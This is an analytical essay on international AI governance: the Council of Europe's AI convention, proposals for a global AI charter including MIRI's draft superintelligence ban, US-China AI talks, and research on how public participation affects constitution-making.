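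A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, then took over the drafting. Its mandate was to write a binding text that contained "general common principles" and was "conducive to innovation", as quoted in the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). These instructions already leaned towards a vague treaty that was gentle on industry, though critics later blamed the Americans for that result.

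### Who was in the room

The committee held ten full sessions between April 2022 and March 2024. The 46 member states negotiated alongside the European Commission, which represented the EU, and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China, India and Russia took no part. The Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine.

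According to the explanatory report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. Meta and Microsoft came to the January 2023 session, according to a report by the Swedish branch of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2023). Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists companies and civil society groups among the non-voting participants.

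Non-member states had no vote in the Committee of Ministers, which would adopt the final text, so they could not block it as India had blocked the test ban in Geneva. They had influence because the Council wanted a treaty that reached beyond Europe. The more it wanted the United States to sign, the more influence American objections had.

### The drafting group closes its doors

At the committee's second session, in September 2022, the United States proposed that a group limited to potential parties should write the text. Observers could still attend the full sessions but not the governments' negotiations over wording. Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour. According to ICC, the committee never formally approved the proposal by consensus.

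The civil liberties group Statewatch repeated a Euractiv news report in *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. According to Euractiv, the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public, and the Council's secretariat recorded the proposal in the minutes as if the committee had agreed to it. Euractiv's unnamed sources said the United States had pressured the secretariat. ICC's report supports the claim that there was no formal decision, but only those sources support the claim about pressure.

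The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, gave the official reason for confidentiality in February 2023. He said that delegates had to be able to take positions "without being quoted in public", and that the aim was not to curtail transparency. Madison made a similar argument for the secrecy rule in Philadelphia.

The excluded groups included Algorithm Watch, Fair Trials and Homo Digitalis, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) criticised the exclusion, noting that civil society had attended every meeting of the earlier committee for two years and had helped it fulfil its mandate. It blamed the change on the urging of non-member states, and partly on the precedent of the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime. In July 2023, organisations still taking part in the full sessions wrote to the chair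 that they deeply regretted their exclusion from the drafting group, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023).

The talks were only partly secret. Statewatch published the restricted first draft with governments' comments. Schneider called the breaches of confidentiality "unacceptable", but at the same session the committee decided to release a revised draft. Two more drafts followed before the final one, so outsiders could see what the text contained but not who had asked for each change.

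Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the convention's preparatory papers and learned in April 2025 that these, including the states' positions, are not open to the public. This is the Council's usual practice. In 1965 its ministers rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory papers of its conventions and agreed to issue explanatory reports that do not reveal each state's position. The practice may help delegates compromise, but it also makes it hard for voters to judge what their own government did in the negotiations.

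### What the drafts lost

The first draft, dated 30 June 2022, covered activities involving AI systems "undertaken by public or private actors". It also gave people affected by AI specific rights, including the right to access relevant records, to have a human review, and to know that they were dealing with a machine.

The revised draft, released in February 2023, was much the same, but the working draft of July 2023 dropped the clause covering private actors directly, the definitions of AI providers and users, and most of the individual rights. One right remained, which entitled people to know that they were interacting with an AI system and, where appropriate, to have the option of a human instead. The final text replaced this with a duty on states to seek to have people notified, where the context makes that appropriate, and dropped the option of a human.

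These cuts came after the drafting group began meeting in private, but it is unclear whether the closure or American pressure caused them. In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* described an American-led push to exclude private companies from the convention and warned that this "might make it not worth the paper it is written on". Stoyanova agrees that the negotiations lowered the level of protection, but finds any single state's influence hard to document because the positions are secret.

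Comparing the treaty with its early drafts can also overstate what was lost. The chair and the secretariat prepared those drafts, and no government had agreed to them. Some of the dropped provisions may never have had enough support among the states.

It is also uncertain whether the excluded organisations would have changed the result if they had been allowed to stay. They already knew what was at stake. An open letter published in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* described the options under discussion, which would let states limit the treaty to public authorities, and opposed a blanket exemption for national security. The organisations had no way to make governments listen, and a seat without a vote would not have given them one. PACE, the Council's own parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors and did not get what it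 wanted either.

### What the treaty covers

Some disagreements lasted until late in the negotiations. The December 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still had competing wordings side by side in brackets. The committee finished in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

The parties must make sure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also follow principles that include transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, data protection and reliability. These apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf.

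For all other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, such measures may be administrative or voluntary and need not involve new legislation.

The treaty therefore reaches some uses of AI and not others, as these examples show:

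| Activity | Does the treaty apply? |
|---|---|
| A welfare office uses AI to decide who gets benefits | Yes |
| A company runs that system under contract for the office | Yes, because it acts for a public authority |
| A bank uses AI to judge who is creditworthy | The state must address the risks, but chooses how |
| Police use AI to investigate a burglary | Yes |
| An intelligence agency, or its contractor, uses AI to protect national security | The state need not apply the treaty |
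| An army uses AI for national defence | No |
| A laboratory tests a system it has not released | No, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The convention's defence exemption copies the wording of the Council's founding statute of 1949, which puts national defence outside the Council's work, so it was not a concession won in these talks.

The negotiators chose to exempt national security activities, whoever carries them out, so a private contractor can benefit as well as a spy agency. Governments must still obey international law and respect their own democratic processes, and the convention still covers any other uses of an exempted system. A state must declare how it will deal with companies but not what it has exempted for national security, so other governments will find it difficult to tell whether it is stretching the exemption. The United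 States was probably not alone in wanting the exemption, since the EU's AI Act has a similar one.

Research matters more for a charter aimed at dangerous AI systems than for a human rights treaty. Much of the work on a system falls outside the convention until a developer releases it. After release, the convention's rules are meant to apply to the system's design and development too.

### Wide participation or an empty treaty?

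Supporters of the compromise can argue that it gave the treaty a chance of reaching the countries where the largest AI companies are based. A stricter text without the United States would mainly have bound European states, and the EU already regulates companies through the AI Act. The compromise also lets signatories accept stricter obligations. Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply the full treaty to private actors, and the EU made a similar declaration when it ratified, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows. A state can change its declaration at any time, and the drafters expected governments to develop their approach as they regulated the private sector further.

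Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstract wording does not necessarily weaken its obligations, because governments must read them together with human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI principles could influence its judgments. That would help people in the 46 member states, but the court has no power over the United States, Canada or Japan.

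The case against the treaty is that a government could ratify it and change almost nothing. Most duties allow a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough. The explanatory report states that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights. For companies, voluntary measures can suffice. Ukraine has already chosen "other appropriate measures", and a country with much larger AI companies could do the same.

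Chile's drafters added what their own supporters wanted, and the wider public rejected the result. The Council of Europe's convention carried the opposite danger to this scope creep, that drafters would remove too much. The governments writing it in Strasbourg would later decide whether to ratify it, so they could take out whatever they did not want to be bound by. Drafters in that position are unlikely to produce a text that shocks their own governments. But each cut also reduces what ratification would achieve, and a state can ask for a cut, sign the treaty and then never ratify it.

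The evidence so far favours the critics, though not decisively. Of the eleven non-members that took part in the talks, five have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and none has ratified. The other six, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed. Two years is not long for a treaty, and the signatories may still ratify. For now, European governments have accepted a weaker text, and no country outside Europe is bound by it.

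The compromise over companies was still better than a treaty limited to public authorities. It places a duty on every party and records each state's choice, so others can see that choice and press the state to do more.

### Two ratifications out of five

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

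| | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Member states of the Council of Europe | 15 | 1 (Bosnia and Herzegovina) |
| States outside the Council of Europe | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 2 |

The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and became the first party. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council's November list showed no new signatures or ratifications as of the 26th. The convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states. Even if all three arrived this month, it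 could not take effect before April 2027.

The EU's ratification counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. According to EU Monitor, the EU negotiated because the treaty was likely to affect its common rules. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so in practice the three must come from the other 19 Council members. All of these except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed.

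The threshold for entry into force is still low. San Marino, Liechtenstein and Andorra, which have fewer than 200,000 inhabitants between them, have all signed, and the treaty would enter into force if they ratified it. Entry into force would then show very little about how much of the world's AI the treaty covers.

The AI convention has been open for signature for 27 months, while the Montreal Protocol took effect much sooner even though its rule for entry into force was more demanding. One likely reason for the difference is that states lose little by waiting to join the AI convention. The Montreal Protocol had a fixed starting date and restricted trade with outsiders, whereas the AI convention has no deadline and no penalty for staying out. Governments also need time to check their laws, and some are doing so. A conference in Zurich in September discussed Switzerland's path towards ratification,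 according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, in the last months of the Biden administration. The Council still listed it as a signatory in September 2026, under President Trump, but it has not ratified and so is not bound by the treaty's obligations. The treaty can enter into force without the United States because no particular state has to ratify it. The United States reportedly pushed hardest to keep private companies out of the treaty, but it has not declared which option it would choose for dealing with them. A state may wait until it ratifies to make that declaration.

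## Plans for a global AI charter and the talks under way

No government has started drafting a global AI charter. The existing plans come from academics, campaigners and research groups. The essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) proposes consulting the users of AI chatbots first. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* (Guerreschi and Savio, 2024) proposes that states call a convention modelled on the Philadelphia Convention. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls for the UN to produce a framework with annexes.

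*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft articles for an agreement that would ban the development of superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit.

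| | Chatbot consultation | Convention of states | UN framework | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | AI models summarising users' answers, then citizens | An assembly that states convene | Governments, with advice from scientists | Governments, led by the United States and China |
| Public's role | Supplies the content and can later replace it | Elections to the assembly | Written comments and regional workshops | None in the drafting |
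| Scope | What AI is for, and what it must never do | AI and digital communications | Six subjects, from testing advanced models to access for poorer countries | Training, chips and research that could lead to superintelligence |
| Legal force | Moral only | Binding | Unclear, since many annexes are guidelines or voluntary schemes | Binding, with sanctions and possibly military force |
| Ratification rule | None for states; a global citizens' assembly could approve the text | 65% of the participating states | None; the text goes to the UN General Assembly | No number, but both the United States and China must join |

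### Asking a billion users

Landemore, who defended Iceland's open drafting, would prefer in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible. She fears AI will advance too quickly for that, so she proposes three stages that run at different speeds.

The AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into an interim draft within months. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, so the companies could ask hundreds of millions of people the same questions in one week. They could also report the answers by region, since Western users may care most about privacy while people in Africa and India may care most about development.

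People would then debate the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Later, local and national citizens' assemblies would send their conclusions to a UN-convened global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the interim draft. If time ran out, the interim draft would remain.

Landemore expects the charter to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court enforces it. She concedes that many governments violate the Declaration daily. States that refused to take part in the charter might lose access to joint safety research or favourable terms for buying chips.

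Her evidence is a handful of company experiments. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, helped collect principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased than the standard version in some areas. In 2025 the company used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. These projects show that companies can question large numbers of people and that strangers can deliberate online. None tested the hardest step, turning hundreds of millions of answers into one text that people with opposing views will accept.

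She admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity, which would limit the text's legitimacy, and that the models would bring their own values to the summary. The Economist compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average person. She also admits that the companies would control the whole process. Having several models argue would leave a record of positions taken and dropped, but a few companies would still own all the models.

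Landemore answers the objection that chatbot users are unrepresentative by noting that men wrote the early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison makes her plan look stronger than it is, because those constitutions created legislatures and amendment procedures that excluded people could eventually use. A text with only moral force creates neither, so any correction would depend on the citizens' assemblies, which she says need money and official standing from governments. The three chatbots she names are also not officially available in mainland China. She does appeal to Chinese technology leaders to join, but without them the first draft would leave out most people in one of the two leading AI powers.

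### Starting without the superpowers

Guerreschi and Savio think most states, even large ones such as Brazil, India and Germany, can do little about AI alone. They take their method from the Annapolis meeting of 1786, where five American states called for the convention that met in Philadelphia the next year. Under their plan, as few as seven diverse states would design the process and recruit dozens more. The states would then call an assembly with a clear mandate and preset rules for electing its members and approving its text.

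The assembly's charter would create a public-private consortium to build the most capable safe AI, along with shared communications infrastructure. The United States and China could join at any time, on equal terms or with somewhat more voting power than other members.

Under the 65% rule, five ratifications would be enough if only seven states took part, and none of the five would need to have a large AI company. The original US rule of nine states out of thirteen was slightly stricter, at 69%, and bound only the states that ratified. Guerreschi and Savio do not say whether their charter would also bind participants that rejected it. If it did, cautious governments would have good reason not to take part.

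They accept that the superpowers might not join. They think the charter would still strengthen its members' position in talks on trade and safety, and other countries could join later. That is a fair case for a group of middle powers, but a group that hoped to build the most capable AI would need a great many chips and would have to buy them mostly from companies in non-member countries.

Guerreschi and Savio also concede that a strong global body could go wrong, as they think American politics has under the influence of concentrated wealth. To guard against this, they rely on safeguards such as periodic revision and citizens' assemblies. Because more than three billion people are illiterate or offline, they want the new organisation to commit to universal literacy, primary education and internet access within a few years. This commitment would widen the charter's scope well beyond AI before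 drafting began.

### A UN framework with annexes

Camelli and de Mooij propose building on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, along with an independent scientific panel to inform it. They want the Dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single instrument with six annexes. One annex would set common methods for testing the most advanced models. Another would help poorer countries obtain computing power through regional centres and a voluntary fund. The rest would cover the integrity of public information, governments' own use of AI, the compatibility of national rules, and the division of work among international bodies.

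The plans allow 24 months. Governments would spend the first six agreeing on the list of annexes and the next twelve in thematic meetings, working mainly from the scientific panel's papers. In the last six they would revise a first draft and send the result to the General Assembly. Companies and civil society could contribute at each stage, but governments would keep control of the negotiated text.

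The plan resembles a framework convention, though it might not be a treaty. General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, and the annexes mix voluntary schemes with rules for online platforms that Camelli and de Mooij want to be enforceable. Member states set up the Dialogue as an informal forum that does not negotiate, so the plan would require them to widen its mandate or move the drafting elsewhere.

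The brief describes other difficulties. The Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions because the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. Major powers may use the Dialogue to compete over standards. Smaller states may end up negotiating with technology companies as well as with other governments.

### A ban led by two governments

Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. They want to halt work on it until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades. Nobody can say in advance how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they limit the computation instead. They count it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

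- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. Some models from 2025 were already over this line, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

Owners would also have to move into a monitored facility any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. The draft prohibits or controls research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

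An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states, and most decisions need a simple majority. Eight members could therefore order an inspection in China or the United States over the objections of both. Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because it can change the rules faster and because they think these two governments hold most of the power over AI.

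As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes them, none of the fifteen articles sets a ratification threshold. The researchers write in their notes that no agreement would be viable unless both the United States and China were parties, so both would have to ratify. American ratification would normally need two thirds of the Senate, which the nuclear test ban treaty failed to win.

The researchers expect most other countries to follow, some of them under pressure. Under the draft treaty, only parties could own large chip clusters. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a party could sabotage or bomb a facility that was working towards superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined. A treaty ordinarily cannot bind countries that have not joined it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many governments would dispute that this right covers an attack on a data centre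 that has not yet harmed anyone.

Leaving would also be difficult, because a state would have to give twelve months' notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters. That condition goes beyond the precedents the researchers found. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such agreements might end, suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their capacity to launch nuclear weapons. It had detailed inspection rules and a set duration. Russia later suspended its part in a successor treaty before it expired, accusing the United States of breaking it.

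Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and could help authoritarian governments monitor researchers. They also say that the political will does not exist. It did not exist two years earlier either, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

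They therefore outline a slower process. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration ruling out some uses of AI, such as a first strike on power grids or hospitals. The two countries would then open secure channels between senior officials, describe their most important systems to each other once a year, and give warning of large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after taking these steps.

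### The UN meeting and the summits

Official talks have not reached the negotiating stage. The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, had more than 2,000 participants. Its mandate provides only for discussion, which the co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia then summarise, so it could not produce a treaty or a negotiated declaration. The next meeting is due in May 2027.

A forum with so little power may still be worth having. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries had no part in earlier international initiatives on AI, and all of them have a seat in the Dialogue. It can draw attention to their concerns, but it cannot make the countries with the most advanced AI respond.

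Governments have also held a separate series of AI summits, which end in declarations that need no ratification. At Bletchley Park in England in 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, supported shared scientific work on the risks of the most advanced systems. The Paris declaration of 2025 put more weight on access for poorer countries, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Its measures are voluntary, which made it easy for governments to accept, so their support is little evidence of what they would do under a binding text.

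### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that every binding plan needs or would at least like to have, are talking to each other directly. President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both sides then announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks concern the systems MIRI wants to ban.

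On the eve of the November talks, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would share methods for testing models and set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning.

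Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The main result on AI came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report.

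How much this covers is uncertain, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" military operations. Only the broader version would cover the many smaller decisions for which armies can use AI, such as choosing a single target. Even the narrower version would go further than the 2024 understanding, which dealt with AI and control of nuclear weapons. Neither version would help one side check what the other is doing.

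It is unclear whether the planned round of the dialogue took place, because AsiaOne mentions no separate session at which officials compared testing methods or settled how the incident line would work. On 23 November the think tank Brookings held a discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were "moving forward" with both projects. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

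The two governments have agreed to parts of the first two steps in MIRI's route, a joint rule about use and a line of communication, but they show little sign of wanting the later ones. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and MIRI's draft would require the United States to give up that lead.

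### Conditions that any AI text faces

A few countries and companies hold most AI capability. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such data centres. A treaty could therefore cover most advanced AI with very few ratifications, but each of those few states would have great leverage if it refused to join. A ban that left one of them out might not last long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

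Companies, not governments, build most of the leading models and hold the information about them. A ratifying state would need domestic law to control its companies, and international testers would need the companies' cooperation to test a model properly. It does help that the supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs. Taiwan's disputed status is a complication, but MIRI's researchers suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

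AI also changes faster than states ratify treaties. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability had been falling threefold each year. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP on the day MIRI's agreement took effect would need about 10²³ two years later. After a little more than four years it would need less than 10²², and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. In the 27 months since the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature, the same trend would have cut the computation needed by a factor of about twelve.

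That is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. Their proposal also lets the head of the technical staff change a limit immediately for up to thirty days, after which either member of the council can veto the change. Steady progress is easier to manage than sudden jumps. They point out that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), saved about two years' worth of computation at once, and that the next such jump could come with little warning.

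Compliance is hard to check because distant seismic stations can't detect a training run as they can an underground nuclear test. Large runs do need thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can count. A hidden cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that MIRI would leave unmonitored, performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need two years of continuous running to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run begun two years later on the same cluster could match the result in under three months.

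Inspectors would also have to do more than count chips. They cannot yet reliably tell from a distance whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one, so they need to be on site. Some chips are already in places that no outside authority has recorded. Research is even harder to observe, and MIRI's researchers would rely on interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find it. They expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so each would want to check for itself.

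## Participation and secrecy compared

Landemore would let hundreds of millions of people help write an AI charter, while the US and Chinese governments are talking in private. Past constitutions offer some support for each approach, because their drafters combined openness and secrecy in very different ways.

| Process | Drafters | The public's part | Closed to the public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
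| United States, 1787 | Delegates from 12 states | Elections to the state ratifying conventions | All of the drafting | In force since 1789 |
| South Africa, 1990–96 | Party negotiators, then an elected assembly | Assembly election, nearly 1.7 million submissions | The main bargains between the two largest parties | In force since 1997 |
| European Union, 2002–05 | Convention of 105, then governments | Open debates, four referendums | The Praesidium's decisions, the governments' bargaining | Two states of 25 refused |
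| Iceland, 2010–13 | 25 individuals without party mandates | Online proposals and comments, advisory referendum | None of the full sessions | Voters approved, parliament never enacted |
| Chile, 2021–22 | 155 elected delegates | Entry referendum, delegate election, exit referendum | None of the full sessions | 62% voted against |
| Chile, 2023 | 24 experts, then an elected council | Council election, exit referendum | Much of the experts' negotiation | 56% voted against |

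Both texts that came into force depended on private bargaining, but so did the failed European constitution. Six cases can't settle whether private bargaining helps. Any yes-or-no feature that exactly two of the six processes share has a one in fifteen chance of matching the two successes by luck. Among ten unrelated features of this kind, there is about an even chance that at least one matches perfectly, and these processes differ in far more than ten ways. They are also not a random sample, since people study most of them because of how they ended.

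The cases can still show how a process worked, and a single case can disprove a claim that something never happens, but estimating a typical effect requires data on many more constitutions.

### Does participation lead to more democracy?

Political scientists have studied larger samples, but mostly to find out whether countries became more democratic after adopting a constitution. These samples leave out drafts that never came into force, including Iceland's and both of Chile's, so they can't show which kind of process gets a text adopted.

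Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They scored the drafting, debate and ratification of each constitution from 0 to 2 for participation. A stage scored 0 if the executive or a ruling party controlled it, 1 if control was mixed, and 2 if the public had a real say. They then compared each constitution's total, from 0 to 6, with the country's Polity score, which rates governments from −10 (autocratic) to +10 (democratic). After controlling for wealth, population, foreign aid and how democratic each country had been before, they found that each extra point for participation was associated with a Polity score 1.2 points higher over the next three years.

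When Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi separated the stages of constitution-making, only drafting had a clear effect on the Polity score. They report a gain of 2.24 points from open drafting in the first three years, and 3.24 in years four to six. In a 2017 book they called the drafting stage "convening" and again found that it mattered most.

Only 17 processes had open drafting, and missing data cut the main analysis to 78 constitutions. The estimate for open debate was 1.11 points, half the estimate for open drafting, but both are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that open drafting is associated with later democracy than that it matters more than open debate.

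Rulers who allow open drafting may already be giving up power, which could itself explain later democracy. To address this, Eisenstadt and colleagues used general strikes in the three years before adoption to predict how open the process would be. This works only if strikes affect later democracy solely through the drafting process, which is doubtful because a wave of strikes can also bring down a government.

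They scored a process as open at the drafting stage if voters had chosen a special drafting body in a free election. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, raise the further objection that such an election only selects representatives. Bulgaria in 1991 and the Czech Republic in 1993 had freely elected drafters, but ordinary citizens had no direct part before, during or after the writing.

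Their explanation is cooperation between rival elites. When no group can write the rules alone, each wants protection against the others, and afterwards each has the means to resist a government that breaks the bargain. They call a drafting body plural if at least two independent parties or groups had seats and passing a text required votes from at least two of them. Their data cover constitutions from 1900 to 2015, excluding those that were adopted by dictatorships and in force mostly under dictatorship.

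Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) published the finished study, and its online appendix gives the basic comparison for 128 constitutions. The figures are average scores on a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1, for the ten years before drafting began and the ten years after adoption.

| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural approval (71 constitutions) | 0.234 | 0.503 | 0.269 |
| No plural approval (57 constitutions) | 0.208 | 0.319 | 0.111 |

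The two groups started at similar levels, and the first rose by 0.158 more. This difference shrinks to 0.065 after controlling for wealth, civil society and the strength of political competition, but remains statistically significant. Agreement among three or more groups did no better than agreement between two. Public consultation and referendums had no statistically significant effect. The political scientist Abrak Saati had also argued, in her doctoral thesis *The Participation Myth* (2015), that mass involvement does not by itself make countries more democratic.

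The findings conflict partly because the samples differ. Eisenstadt and colleagues include texts that were never meant to produce democracy, such as China's 1978 constitution, which makes open processes look better by comparison. Both teams treat South Africa as a success, but Eisenstadt and colleagues cite it for the public's influence on the debate, while Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer cite it as a model of elite cooperation.

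The disagreement has since narrowed. In *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019), Eisenstadt and Maboudi examined 195 constitutions and concluded that when they considered popular participation and the inclusion of groups together, inclusion was what mattered. They also point out that the three most participatory processes up to then, in Iceland, Egypt (2012) and Chile (the 2016 consultation), had all failed.

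However, inclusion is hard to measure. Both of Chile's elected bodies would probably count as plural under the 2018 paper's rule, because no single party could pass a text alone. But in each body, the votes came from allies on one side of politics. The rule can show that a text needed cooperation to pass, but not whether opponents cooperated.

### What the public can change

Hudson argues that public participation changed the constitutional text more in Iceland than in South Africa because strong parties filter out suggestions from the public. Brazil provides a third test. Its parties were weak, and citizens sent 61,000 proposals to the congress that wrote the 1988 constitution. According to *The impact of public participation in constitution making*, the effect on the text was scattered, greater than in South Africa and smaller than in Iceland. Hudson concedes in *Author Interview* that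 connecting submissions to the final text was a serious methodological problem. The three countries also differ in much besides their parties, so party strength may not explain the results.

Egypt in 2012 fits his account fairly well. Maboudi and Nadi analysed more than 650,000 online votes and comments on draft articles. The drafters were more likely to change articles that the public disliked, and, as in Iceland, they changed articles on rights and freedoms most readily. After the non-Islamist members boycotted the assembly, public feedback had much less effect. The remaining members faced less opposition inside the assembly and apparently had less reason to listen to people outside it. The constitution lasted only about six months.

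A referendum at the end may affect what drafters write even if the public submits no proposals. Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount (2008), in *The Citizen as Founder*, compared 413 constitutions and counted how many of six kinds of public office each made elective. The average was 2.26 where voters had ratified the text and 1.8 where they had not. Of the constitutions that voters ratified, 87% provided for future referendums, compared with 45% of the whole sample. But ratified constitutions were no more likely than others to let citizens propose laws. Drafters may be offering voters more power in return for a yes vote. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that countries with democratic habits may instead simply prefer both a referendum at the end and more elections afterwards.

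Participation could still win support for a text it did not change. Hirschl and Hudson (2024), in *A Fair Process Matters*, tested this in six countries with two survey experiments on an invented constitution. In one experiment, 1,150 people in Australia, Britain, Ireland and Switzerland completed both rounds, first reading five short articles, on subjects from the right to life to the powers of an ombudsman, and later a revised version. Some people said which way they wanted each article to change, and the revisions then followed those wishes, contradicted them or were random. Another group read how the drafters were using public comments.

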